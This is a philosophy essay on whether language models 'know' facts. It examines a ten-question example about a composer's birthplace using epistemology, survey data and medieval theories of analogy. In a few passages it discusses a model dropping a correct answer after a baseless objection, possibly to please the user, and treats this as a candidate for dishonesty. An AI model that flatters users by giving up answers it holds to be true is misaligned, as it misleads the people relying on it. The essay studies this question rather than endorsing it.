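Both groups liked the virtue definition, which 62 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists rated 4 or 5. On true belief, 49 per cent of the philosophers disagreed with the definition, while 52 per cent of the computer scientists agreed. But the survey left out the coherence requirement, so these figures concern a much weaker definition than the one Llama failed to meet. The predictive definition comes closest to how researchers test models, yet 60 per cent of the philosophers rejected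 it. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their statement put some people off.

Only 11 per cent of the philosophers, or about six people, said that language models have knowledge now, and 54 per cent said that they do not. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent no. Others were undecided or found the question unclear. Larger shares of both groups, 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists, thought that models could have knowledge in theory. So most of these philosophers would reject step 4 of the argument, that people speak truly when they say a model knows something.

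A third of the philosophers surveyed thought knowledge should have different definitions for humans and non-humans, and 30 per cent thought it should have the same one. Among computer scientists, 44 per cent favoured different definitions and 34 per cent the same. The question bears directly on whether "know" is univocal, but a view about how we should define a word is not evidence of what it means now. Someone might want a new definition for machines because she thinks the present one excludes them. The respondents were also volunteers, whom Fierro and colleagues recruited in or before 2024 through mailing lists and contacts at universities.

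### Could the answer easily have been wrong?

Many epistemologists, including Ernest Sosa and Williamson, hold that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock that reads five past three, and it happens to be five past three. Her belief about the time is true, but it would have been false if she had looked a few minutes later, so she does not know the time.

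Beliefs about a birthplace need a slightly different test. The composer could not easily have been born elsewhere, so even a true belief formed by sticking a pin in a map could not easily have been false. To exclude that case, defenders of safety ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false answer to the same question. The pin method fails this test because the pin could easily have landed on another town.

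Whether a model's wrong answers in some contexts rule out knowledge depends on how broadly we describe its method. Errors on the plain question always count, but errors on other questions about the birthplace count only if we describe the method as answering any question about it. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it also arises for people. A pupil can know the answer when her teacher asks in English even if she would misunderstand a question in Finnish.

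Even on the narrow description, seven right answers are not much evidence. Suppose all seven answered the plain question. A model that gets that question wrong one time in three would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting seven right in a row, even though its answers would not be safe.

The accounts reach different verdicts on the ten-question example:

| Account of knowledge | Does the model know the birthplace? |
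|---|---|
| True belief in a coherent system | No, if all its answers express beliefs, because some of them contradict the right answer |
| Belief that supports correct predictions | No, if the ten questions are a fair sample, because 70 per cent is well below 95; perhaps, if most relevant questions are plain ones |
| Justified true belief | Only if it can give a sound reason or researchers can trace one |
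| Intellectual virtue | Perhaps, if its right answers come from recall and not from guessing |
| Knowledge as basic | Yes on the loosest reading, but then it also "knows" three wrong towns |
| Safe belief | Only if it rarely errs in contexts close to the one in which it answered correctly |

With the exception of justification, a person who gave the same ten answers would get much the same verdicts.

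### People who know but go wrong

Step 1 of the argument also has to be true of people. Colin Radford's 1966 example of Jean, a French Canadian, suggests that someone can know things without answering readily or confidently. As Ambardekar recounts in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Jean sincerely says that he knows no English history and needs prompts during a quiz. He feels that he is guessing, yet he gets many dates right, including 1603 for Queen Elizabeth's death. Radford concluded that Jean knew that she died in 1603 without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory with.

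Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tried similar stories on passers-by at an American university. In one, a student called Kate has memorised the date of the queen's death but panics when her teacher announces that one minute is left. She thinks she is guessing and writes "1603". Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87 per cent said that she did, but when another 30 were asked whether she believed it, only 37 per cent said that she did.

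Kate still gives the right answer, so her case doesn't show that someone can know a fact and answer wrongly. A closer match for the model is Ben, who has read that a bridge on his way to work is closed but is enjoying his music and drives towards the bridge anyway. Two thirds of the respondents said that Ben knows the bridge is closed, and half said that he believes it.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel want to show only that it is not eccentric to think that people can know things they do not fully believe. They do not claim that a survey can settle the matter. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, defend the orthodox view that knowledge requires belief, but they include dispositional beliefs, which a person can have even when they do not come to mind. Kate could have such a belief throughout her panic. The lecture *The Varieties of Knowledge* describes a related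 distinction in Plato's *Theaetetus* between possessing a piece of knowledge and using it.

If Ben knows that the bridge is closed, knowledge does not guarantee the right response in every ordinary situation. A defender of the argument can adopt the weaker premise that someone who knows a fact responds correctly unless something interferes. Panic interfered with Kate's recall, and music distracted Ben. The argument then depends on whether a reworded prompt can also count as interference.

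Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, gives a rough test for such excuses, which is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the original description useless. By that standard, we cannot excuse every error that follows a rewording. People who hear that a model knows a birthplace expect it to answer correctly when they ask in their own words, and they could no longer expect this if rewording always counted as an excuse. Excusing an error on one very odd sentence would weaken that expectation less.

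### Between believing and not believing

In *In Between* (2001), Schwitzgebel argued that sometimes it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes a claim or that they don't. His later paper gives the example of Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment than when other students do. Schwitzgebel says she has some of the dispositions that make up a belief in equality but lacks others.

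He compares her to a computer that runs well except just after a print job, when it crashes. It is fair to call the computer stable if his son wants it for games on a flight, but not if a friend wants to print a dissertation. A careful owner would say when it crashes instead of calling it stable or unstable.

The model in the ten-question example fits this description well. Someone who only wants to know where the composer was born can reasonably say that the model has the right belief about the town, but someone who is listing composers by birthplace, and so asks the question in reverse, cannot. A full description would list the contexts in which the model gets the town right and those in which it doesn't.

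In-between belief is different from middling confidence. Juliet finds the case for the races being equal compelling, but her other reactions don't fit that conclusion. She is not 60 per cent sure of it. A single number also cannot show which questions a model gets wrong, though it might measure how often the model gets one question right.

Other philosophers deny that such cases are in between. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman would say that Juliet believes what she sincerely judges, and Gendler calls the conflicting reactions "aliefs". This view is hard to apply to a model that produces every answer in the same way, with no separate habits for its considered judgement to oppose. Darrell Rowbottom holds that people in such cases shift between believing a claim and believing its opposite. The model would then have the right belief about the town at some times and wrong beliefs at others.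 Brie Gertler holds that such people believe both at once, so the model could have contradictory beliefs.

All these views are about people, and none of them implies that "believe" has a different sense when applied to someone inconsistent. Schwitzgebel's view makes the word vague, but a vague word can have one sense and still leave some cases undecided.

### Fragmented belief

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis offered another way to describe inconsistent people. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs could not all be true. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, with different fragments guiding him in different situations. Once he noticed the conflict, he changed his mind.

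Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea with tables that pair each cue with the information available to someone under that cue. A person may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. The information is available to her for recognising the word and unavailable for finding it. For the ten-question example, the table would look like this:

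| Cue | What is available to the model |
|---|---|
| The plain question about his birthplace | The right town |
| The reworded question | A wrong town |
| "Which composer was born in...?", with the right town filled in | Another composer, and a wrong birthplace for the first one |
| An objection without a reason | Another wrong town, although the right one was available a moment earlier |

On this view, the answer to "Does the model know where a composer was born?" depends on the task, which the question doesn't specify. The model may have the right information for one task and lack it for another. We can usually leave the task out when we talk about people, because someone who can say where a composer was born can normally use that information for most other tasks.

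But we could draw up such a table even for a model that picked towns at random, by listing its answers under each cue. The table describes fragments of belief only if the answer in each row stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded, and the information in that row affects other answers under the same cue. If rewording the question produces a different town every time, the model lacks the right birthplace under that cue, but it has no fragment containing a wrong one.

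### Do models go wrong in the way people do?

Some of the model's failures have human counterparts. Gekhman and colleagues found models that could rank a right answer above wrong ones but not produce it, much as a person can recognise "dreamt" as the right answer without having thought of it. Like the model, people also give in to baseless objections.

The failure on the reversed question is less familiar. We would expect someone who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother to be able to name Pfeiffer's son, at least after a moment's thought, but GPT-4 often could not. The three different wrong towns also look more like guesses than a false belief, because a person with a false belief about the birthplace would probably give the same wrong town each time.

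Corrections also work differently. Ben remembers the email when he sees the closed bridge. A model can notice a contradiction if both answers are in its context, but its weights don't change, so the next conversation begins without the correction. This difference may not matter for knowledge. In Schwitzgebel's version of the story, Ben makes the same mistake the next morning. Some patients with amnesia can't retain any new correction, yet they still know facts they learned before their illness.

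An unusual pattern of errors counts against knowledge only if the usual pattern is part of what "know" means. That is doubtful even for animals. If someone moves a garden bench, a dog may fail to find its bone, a mistake no person would make, but people still say the dog knew where the bone was. In the survey by Fierro and colleagues, only 7 per cent of the computer scientists and 22 per cent of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things. The question did not specify animals or machines, so the result does not show that the respondents would accept every unusual pattern of errors.

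### Unstable answers and stable beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. Whether the models have beliefs is harder to say, and instability in their behaviour is potentially the most serious reason for doubt. According to interpretationism, a view of the mind, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain a complex pattern of behaviour. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as different ways of pursuing one goal.

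The same problem affects representationalism. If a model's representation of the right town does not guide its answers across different prompts, that representation may not play the role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the matter easier to settle, because researchers can look inside a model in ways they cannot look inside a person.

They suggest two replies that deserve more work. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. A session that plays chess may want to win and have no interest in poetry, while another writes poems. If someone asked the questions about the composer in separate conversations, the conflicting answers would come from different agents, and no single agent would be inconsistent.

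This reply works better for goals than for facts. The chess player and the poet run on the same weights, so whatever those weights retain about a composer is available to both. If they are separate agents, it is also unclear what people mean when they say that "the model" knows the birthplace. And the reply cannot explain why, within one conversation, the model gives the right town and then withdraws it after an objection.

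The other reply is that a model may have stable beliefs but not always state them. It might, for example, say whatever it takes to please the user. The contradictions would then be evidence of lying. This explains the withdrawal well enough, but not the error after the rewording, since nothing suggests the user wanted a wrong town.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be honest both times.

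Recent systems complicate the question. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that write code, run tests and change their plans when the tests fail. A natural explanation is that such an agent believes a certain file contains an error and wants to fix it. But its goals come from a user's prompt, and it typically starts each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question remains open and call for more research on how stable models' outputs are.

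### When incoherence is a fault

Something can contain conflicting information without believing any of it. Two pages of an encyclopedia may give different birthplaces for a composer, but the encyclopedia does not therefore have contradictory beliefs. People who call a model incoherent often mean that its beliefs conflict, and conflicting information alone does not show this.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. Before calling a model irrational, we need to establish that it has beliefs and that the rules of coherence apply to them.

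Hofweber and colleagues think the answer depends on how the model was trained. A false belief is defective even if it is helpful. The internal states of a model that has had only pretraining do not have to meet that standard, because their function is to help predict text, and they can do that well while misrepresenting the world. Much of the training text is also false or contradictory, so a model that reproduces its contradictions may be working as it should.

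Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states may acquire the function of being true, and then they can be beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so the model ought not to hold both. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they think is true, and that it is unclear exactly what gives a state this function.

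They extend the argument to degrees of confidence. To measure a model's confidence in a claim, they ask whether it is the case and compare the probabilities of assent and dissent:

confidence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

Suppose we ask a model whether the composer was born in a particular town, and he was. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.15, and the rest goes to evasive replies. If we leave those out, its confidence that he was born there is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. If the same method gives a confidence of 0.4 that he was not born there, the two figures add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1.

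A model that aims at truth has a reason to avoid incoherent confidence. We can score its confidence by adding up the squared distances from the truth, where 1 stands for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower totals are better. Suppose its confidence is 0.8 that he was born there and 0.4 that he was not. If he was born there, the total is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20, while the coherent figures 0.7 and 0.3 total 0.18. If he was not, the totals are 1.00 and 0.98, so the coherent figures are better in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent figures, some coherent figures are closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

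A model could be coherent in this sense without being consistent across contexts. The measure uses one form of question, so the model's figures could add up perfectly for that form even if its answers changed when the question was reworded.

Even when a model does contradict itself, it is hard to say why. A chat model has learned both to predict contradictory text and to answer truthfully, so its inconsistent answers could mean that it fell short of the standards for belief, or that it learned its training text well. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate these explanations by training models on text with a known amount of contradiction. In a companion study, they found that a model's internal probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, which they take as support for the view that rational norms affect models.

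They also argue that norms for changing one's mind do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. If so, a model breaks no such norm when it gives up the right town after a baseless objection. Their argument seems less plausible for an agent that runs a test and corrects its code when the test fails.

A critic who says that a model's beliefs are incoherent grants that it has beliefs, so the incoherence cannot show that it has none. Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability avoids this problem because it concerns whether the model's behaviour is too disorganised for any set of beliefs, coherent or not, to explain.

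### Standards, senses and prompts

Contextualists about knowledge hold that the truth of "she knows" depends partly on the speaker's situation. Keith DeRose's best-known example is about a man who drives past his bank on a Friday and sees long queues. He says he knows it will be open on Saturday, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In another version, a lot depends on his depositing a cheque before Monday, and his wife reminds him that banks change their hours. He now says he doesn't know and had better check. His evidence is the same in both versions, and DeRose thinks both remarks can be true.

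Lewis defended a similar view in "Elusive Knowledge" (1996). He argued that someone knows a claim if her evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those we properly ignore. A possibility becomes harder to ignore once a speaker mentions it. Lewis did not require belief, and he allowed that a timid student with no confidence in an answer might still know it. But he did require evidence, which he took to be experience and memory. To apply his definition to a model, we would have to decide whether anything it retains from training counts as memory.

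Contextualism would allow different speakers to reach different verdicts on the same ten answers. A quiz host who only ever asks the plain question might truly say that the model knows the birthplace, while a biographer checking facts for a book might truly say that it doesn't. They would not contradict each other, so "know" would fail the first of Scotus's tests for a univocal concept. But the same thing would happen if they were talking about a person, so the shift would not support the idea that "know" has one sense for people and another for models. Contextualists often compare the word to "here", which refers to different places when different people say it but always follows the same rule. Their critics reply that higher stakes affect only what it is sensible to say, not whether "he knows" is true.

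"Context" has two meanings in this debate. Contextualists mean the situation of the speaker who says "knows", whereas in consistency tests the context is the text that the model receives. Either can change without the other, as when the biographer raises her standards but the prompt stays the same. Neither kind of change gives "know" a new sense. The word would have a different sense for models only if it required something different of a model than of a person, even when one speaker judged both by equally strict standards. For example, a model might only have to store the information, while a person would also have to believe it.

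People may be stricter with models without noticing. A pupil who correctly names someone's birthplace in an exam usually gets credit for knowing it, even though the question was asked only once and in one wording. Some researchers want a model to answer every paraphrase of the question correctly before they credit it with the same knowledge. If we then say that the pupil knows the birthplace and the model doesn't, the difference may come from how hard we tested them.

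## Is a model's knowledge analogical, and by which kind of analogy?

Suppose "knows" has a different but related sense when we apply it to a language model. Theories of analogy give several accounts of how the two senses are related, and each account sets a different condition for the truth of "The model knows where the composer was born". We can compare the model with Ann, who read the composer's biography last year and remembers the town.

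### Knowing through other people

Under analogy of attribution, only people know things in the proper sense, and a model "knows" because of its relation to them. Similarly, a diet is called healthy because it causes health, and urine because it is a sign of health. A model can be related to human knowledge in either way. It can be a cause, because people who ask it where the composer was born may learn the town from it, or a sign, because its training text includes books by people who knew the town.

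The two relations give different results in the ten-question example. If we look to the model's sources, the sentence is true as long as the right answers come from a biographer who knew the town, and the three wrong answers hardly matter. If we look to its users, the sentence is true only if asking the model is a good way to find out where he was born, which is doubtful when three answers in ten are wrong. A user who happens to get the right town from such a model has a true belief, but on many accounts of knowledge she doesn't know it.

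The results also differ when nobody knew the fact beforehand. Suppose an agent built on a language model runs tests and finds a program error that no programmer had noticed. No human knew about the error, so the model can't "know" about it through a human source. It can still "know" about it in the way that a diet is healthy, because a programmer who read its report would learn of the error.

Klima's (2022) argument in *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural* would support looking to the sources, although he doesn't discuss attribution. The concept *dog* is universal because it applies to every dog, including dogs the thinker has never met. The written word "dog" is universal too, but only because people use it to express that concept. Klima follows Aquinas in holding that nothing material can form a universal concept by itself. The eye is material, and it registers a particular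 dog at a particular place and time. To form the concept, the intellect has to leave out the place and time, so Aquinas concludes that the intellect is immaterial. If he is right, the information a computer processes is only "secondarily universal", as written words are, because a computer is material.

Anyone who thinks that brains form universal concepts will reject this argument. The fact that a model gets its information from people is also not enough to show analogy of attribution, since Ann got hers from a biographer and still knows the town in the proper sense. Attribution also requires that nothing in the model itself amounts to knowledge. Klima could argue for this by saying that Ann understands the biography through her own concepts, while a model has no concepts of its own, but that again depends on Aquinas's view of the intellect.

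The analogy of attribution also fits encyclopedias. The people who wrote an encyclopedia knew someone's birthplace and its readers learn it, yet we say the encyclopedia gives the birthplace, not that it knows it. If "knows" meant only these relations to people, it would be hard to explain why we apply the word to models but not to reference books.

### A likeness between relations

Under analogy of proportionality, some state of the model is to its answers as Ann's knowledge is to what she says and does. Ann's knowledge explains why she names the right town when someone asks. It also lets her work out which country the composer was born in and go to the right railway station if she wants to see his house. For the sentence to be true, something in the model must explain its answers in a comparable way.

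This condition concerns the model itself, so the experiments with probes and altered activations bear on it. It also explains why encyclopedias don't qualify, since nothing in an encyclopedia uses the entry on the composer to answer a question about him.

The likeness is only partial in the ten-question example. The model answers the plain question correctly but fails when the question is reworded or reversed, or after an objection. A defender of proportionality has to decide how much of what Ann's knowledge does must have a counterpart in the model. The model probably knows the birthplace if answering the plain question is enough, but probably doesn't if its state must also support answering the reversed question.

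The other side of the comparison also has a difficulty, because Ann's answers are assertions and a model's outputs may not be. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that they assert nothing. If so, calling them "answers" already extends a human word, and the likeness in knowledge depends on a likeness in assertion. A defender of the analogy can accept this, but has to explain how the outputs are like assertions without saying that they express what the model knows.

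Scotus's followers would object that if we can state how two things are alike, we have a word that applies univocally to both. The objection is stronger here than in theology because researchers can examine a model. Clarke could maintain that nobody can state exactly what God's knowledge and ours have in common, partly because nobody can examine God's knowledge. If researchers found a state that made a model answer correctly about a fact in most contexts and use that fact in its plans, then "has a state that does this" would apply to Ann and to the model in the same sense. Proportionality would then have led to a functional concept of the kind Alston proposed.

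### Metaphor and plain equivocation

"The car doesn't want to start" is a good way to say that the car keeps failing to start, though it is literally false. If "The model knows where he was born" is a metaphor, it is also literally false, but it conveys that the model answers as someone who knew might answer. That could be a fair description of how the model handles the plain question, even if the model has no beliefs.

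Metaphor and proper proportionality both depend on a likeness, so a likeness alone doesn't distinguish them. McInerny argued against Cajetan that the difference depends on whether the word's meaning has come to cover the new case. One clue is what speakers are willing to infer. People who say that a car doesn't want to start don't conclude that it would prefer to do something else, but someone who says that a model knows a person's birthplace may well rely on its answer and be surprised if it is wrong.

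Usage can also change. "Memory" first applied to people and animals, but it is now also the ordinary word for a computer component, so "This laptop has more memory than that one" can be literally true. If the use of "knows" changed in the same way, "The model knows where he was born" could become literally true without any change in the model.

"Know" is not merely equivocal when applied to people and models, because its two senses are related, unlike those of "bank". Some technical definitions do stray far from ordinary use. By the definition Gekhman and colleagues use, a model can have perfect knowledge of which company makes a bus while usually naming the wrong one. But they had a reason to choose the word, because ranking the right answer first is something like recognising it. If the senses were unrelated, the choice would be a coincidence, and there would be no point in testing a model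 with the questions we put to pupils.

### Is whoever knows reliable?

Scotus required a univocal word to work as the middle term of a syllogism. We can try this with "knows":

- Whoever knows where the composer was born will reliably name the town.
- The model knows where the composer was born.
- Therefore the model will reliably name the town.

If the ten questions are a fair sample, the model answers three in ten wrongly, so the conclusion is false. "Knows" may have changed its sense between the premises, as "healthy" did in the argument that urine is an animal. Or the first premise may be false, even of people, since a pupil who knows the town may forget it under pressure and name another. Or the second premise may be false, because the model doesn't know.

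We can't use the test to decide which explanation is right. A valid argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so the failure shows that no single sense of "knows" makes both premises true. Someone who thinks the word is analogical must also establish that each premise is true in some sense of its own, and the failure doesn't show that. In the argument about urine, we can establish it separately, because a vet can confirm that the urine is healthy without considering whether it is an animal. But people disagree about whether there is any sense in which the model knows the birthplace.

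The argument also depends on what "whoever" covers. If it covers only people, the first premise doesn't apply to models, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if "knows" had the same sense throughout.

A defender of analogy can repair the argument by stating what the two cases share. If "knows where he was born" means having a state that produces the right answer to the plain question, the premises support only the conclusion that the model will reliably answer that question, which may well be true. But the middle term then has one sense, so the repaired argument supports Scotus more than Cajetan.

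Other arguments with "knows" may work for models even if this one doesn't. Whatever anyone knows is true, so if the model knows that the composer was born in a certain town, he was born there. That inference seems as good for the model as for Ann. Another argument concerns honesty. Whoever knows the right town and names another to please a listener is being dishonest. The model knows the town, and it named another to please the user who objected. Therefore the model was dishonest. Someone who thinks that the model "knows" only by attribution will reject this conclusion, because passing on other people's knowledge does not make something capable of lying. We can learn more about what a speaker means by "knows" from several such arguments than from one.

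Scotus's other test, contradiction, is just as hard to apply. Suppose Ann hears the model answer the plain question and says it knows where the composer was born. Her brother has seen all ten answers and says it doesn't. If Ann takes back her claim when he shows her the errors, they probably meant the same thing by "knows". If she replies that she meant only that the model can name the town, perhaps they never contradicted each other. But people also retreat to a weaker claim to avoid admitting a mistake, so we can't tell from her reply what she meant at first.

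### "Ann and the model both know"

Linguists have a test for ambiguity that doesn't require agreement on premises. Arnold Zwicky and Jerrold Sadock examined it, along with similar tests, in 1975. When two subjects share one verb phrase, we expect the phrase to have the same sense for both. "Ann and her brother both went to the bank" can't naturally mean that she went to the river and he went to see a cashier. If "know" had unrelated senses for people and models, "Ann and the model both know where the composer was born" should sound like a pun, but it doesn't seem to.

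This is some evidence against plain equivocation, but it is weaker evidence against analogy. "The dog and its diet are both healthy" also sounds natural, although "healthy" is the standard example of an analogical word. Many words with closely related senses behave this way. We can say that lunch was delicious but took two hours, even though "lunch" means the food in the first case and the event in the second.

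Zwicky and Sadock pointed out another limit, which arises when one sense of a word includes the other. "Dog" can mean any dog or only a male one. "Rex and Bella are both dogs" sounds fine because the wider sense covers both, so the sentence can't show whether the narrower sense exists. "Know" might likewise have a wide sense, such as having the right information available, and a narrow one that also requires belief and good reasons. "Ann and the model both know" would then sound natural even if only Ann knew in the narrow sense.

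An odd-sounding sentence wouldn't prove that the senses differ, either. "Ann and the teapot both know where the composer was born" is absurd because teapots don't know anything, not because "know" has a special sense for them.

### Who has denied that the words are univocal?

In January 2025, the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, challenged the assumption that "intelligence" applies to people and AI in the same way. According to the note, human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, while researchers understand AI's intelligence functionally, judging a system by whether it produces appropriate responses, however it produces them. The note's example is the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's. The note concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

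These paragraphs reject univocity but don't identify what relation, if any, connects the two senses. The note, however, quotes a definition that suggests one. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined the problem of artificial intelligence as getting a machine to act in ways we would call intelligent in a person. We can't explain that sense of "intelligent" without mentioning human intelligence, just as we can't explain "healthy" food without mentioning an animal's health.

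Yet the note also describes AI's computational abilities as "only a fraction" of what the human mind can do. A fraction is part of the whole, so people and machines could both be intelligent in the functional sense, and people could also have much else, such as moral judgement and openness to God. Knowing where a composer was born seems to require little of what the note reserves for people. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) also concerns AI, but its stated subject is the protection of the human person.

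In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) hold that we attribute knowledge to animals, databases and AI only "metaphorically or analogically", without distinguishing metaphor from analogy. They think that language models lack both the belief and the justification that the traditional definition of knowledge requires, so they regard crediting a model with human-like knowledge as a category mistake, like asking how much the number seven weighs. They propose the term "knowledgeS", with S for "simulated", for the structured text that models produce.

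Krzanowski and Lipińska's charge of a category mistake applies only to people who use "know" in its ordinary sense, not to someone who says that a model knows a birthplace and means it analogically. The charge also assumes that machines lack mental states, which people who argue that models have beliefs dispute. Krzanowski and Lipińska note that reliabilism, the view that a belief can be knowledge if it comes from a dependable process, allows that machines can know things, but they set such theories aside. "KnowledgeS" also has a practical drawback, because it refers to what a model produces and so can't distinguish a model that has retained the right town from one that guessed it.

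Tabaczek (2024) asks in *Virtuous AI?* whether AI can have virtues in Aquinas's sense, and reaches a more conciliatory conclusion. He starts from a thin definition: a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition to use a power well, and it improves whatever has it. An AI system might meet this definition. His example is a program that corrects spelling from a dictionary and, after training, begins to recognise words the dictionary leaves out.

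Aquinas counts knowledge (*scientia*) among the virtues of the intellect. It is the habit of drawing correct conclusions from sound premises, and it depends on understanding, which grasps first principles, and on wisdom, which considers the highest causes and ultimately God. Tabaczek doubts that AI can have understanding or wisdom. He adds that the reasoning involved in *scientia* requires grasping meaning as well as manipulating symbols, so it seems to belong to humans alone. He nevertheless suggests calling a system's ability to gather, sort and combine information by logical rules "artificial" or "machine" knowledge. He regards this as an analogue of human knowledge, and says that anyone who uses the term must explain how it differs from the human kind.

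*Scientia* is much narrower than "knowledge" in English. Ann read the composer's birthplace in a book rather than deriving it from first principles, so she has no *scientia* of it either. Tabaczek's reasons for denying *scientia* to AI therefore leave open whether a model could know a birthplace in the way Ann does.

Tabaczek's thin definition of virtue as a "stable and reliable disposition" is also open to Scotus's objection. If the definition applies to a person and a program in the same sense, then "virtue" has a univocal use, and the analogical use adds only what is special to people. Tabaczek compares his distinction to the philosopher Robert Audi's distinction between acting in accordance with a virtue and acting from it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only for fear of being caught acts in accordance with honesty but not from it. Similarly, a model could give the answer a knowledgeable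 person would give without answering from knowledge. The model and the person would then differ in what explains their answers, but "knowledge" could still have the same sense when applied to both.

Tabaczek expects some readers to complain that "machine knowledge" blurs the line between people and machines. His alternative is to invent new words for what AI systems do. New words would prevent confusion, but each would need a definition, which would probably have to explain how the state it names resembles knowledge.

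### Knowers above and below us

Aquinas holds that we learn the word "wise" from people but that it fits God better. We also learn "knows" from people, but no one who calls a model's knowledge analogical thinks the word fits the model better than it fits Ann. In this respect, saying that a model knows is more like calling food healthy, since each word best fits the case from which we learn it.

Aquinas's argument against univocity doesn't carry over to models, because it depends on God having no parts, and a neural network has billions of weights. His principle that effects resemble their causes doesn't show that models know things either. A house resembles its builder's plan rather than the builder, and a model trained on the writing of people who know things may likewise resemble the writing more than the people.

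Angels also rank above human beings in Aquinas's account of minds. *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology* rejects the analogy between angels and computers. It argues that the gap between them cannot be bridged, because Aquinas's angels grasp truths at once, without reasoning step by step.

His remarks on animals are a closer precedent, because there too people apply a word for a human excellence to something that has less of it. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he accepts that people call some animals prudent, although he denies that animals reason or choose. He attributes their orderly behaviour to inclinations that God gave them. He compares them to an arrow, which flies to the target as if it had reason to guide it, and to clocks, whose movements show their makers' reason. He adds that natural things are to God's art as artificial things are to human art.

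This passage contains both kinds of analogy. The order in a clock's movements comes from its maker's reason, which fits analogy of attribution, while the comparison between natural and artificial things is an analogy of proportion. Among medieval writers, Albert the Great and Aquinas treated animal prudence as imperfect or particular prudence, whereas Giles of Rome and Scotus treated it as prudence by analogy.

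Medieval philosophers also disagreed about how much an animal's mind contributes. John Buridan, a philosopher in fourteenth-century Paris, argued that a thirsty horse wants water in general, since it will drink whatever water it finds first. He concluded that a material power can be directed at something universal. Klima replies on Aquinas's behalf that the horse merely reacts in the same way to each bucket, just as any bucket of water may put out a small fire without the water having a concept of fire. A similar question arises when a model names the right town in response to many wordings of a question. It may grasp one fact, or it may merely react to each wording in a way that happens to give the same result.

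Tabaczek would place a model closer to the clock than to the horse. He thinks animals have goals that belong to their nature, whereas engineers impose an AI system's goals from outside. He allows that the system might develop new goals, but thinks these would still derive from what its engineers built into it.

Aquinas argues that animals don't reason because all animals of the same kind act in the same way, as every swallow builds the same sort of nest. He takes this uniformity as a sign that they lack judgement. In the argument from inconsistency, a model's varying answers are a sign that it lacks knowledge. The two inferences are compatible, because a person can adapt what she does to new circumstances by reasoning and still, if she knows where a composer was born, keep giving the same answer. The model in the ten-question example varies its answer where someone who knew it would not,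 and this variation is no evidence that the model deliberates.

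## Is "the model knows" an approximation?

If someone says that Mary arrived at three o'clock when she actually arrived fifteen seconds after three, the statement is false, but nobody would complain. "The model knows where the composer was born" may be false in the same harmless way. "Knows" would then have its ordinary sense, and the statement would be close enough to the truth for the speaker's purpose.

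Approximation differs from analogy in how the speaker answers an objection. "This food is healthy" is true in a sense related to the one we use for a healthy dog. If we object that the food has no health of its own, the speaker will reply that she never said it had. But someone who says "Mary arrived at three" will admit that Mary arrived fifteen seconds later and say that it doesn't matter.

The example of Mary comes from *Pragmatic Halos* (Lasersohn 1999), which argues that loose talk does not give words extra senses. We may say "The townspeople are asleep" when a few are awake. If the sentence could mean that nearly all are asleep, we could mention the exceptions without contradicting ourselves. But "Although the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" sounds contradictory. Lasersohn concludes that "The townspeople are asleep" means that all of them are, and that speakers often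 say slightly false things.

*The Dynamics of Loose Talk* describes a rival view, on which "9 o'clock" has a second sense that covers the time from 8.55 to 9.05. The phrase would presumably need further senses for longer and shorter intervals. On that view, loose talk is true in an extra sense, which makes it much harder to distinguish from analogy.

Lasersohn's test gives no clear result for "knows". "The model knows where he was born, although it has no beliefs" sounds contradictory to people who think knowledge requires belief. Others may accept it, since many people say a panicking student knows a date but does not believe it.

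### Undressing an orange

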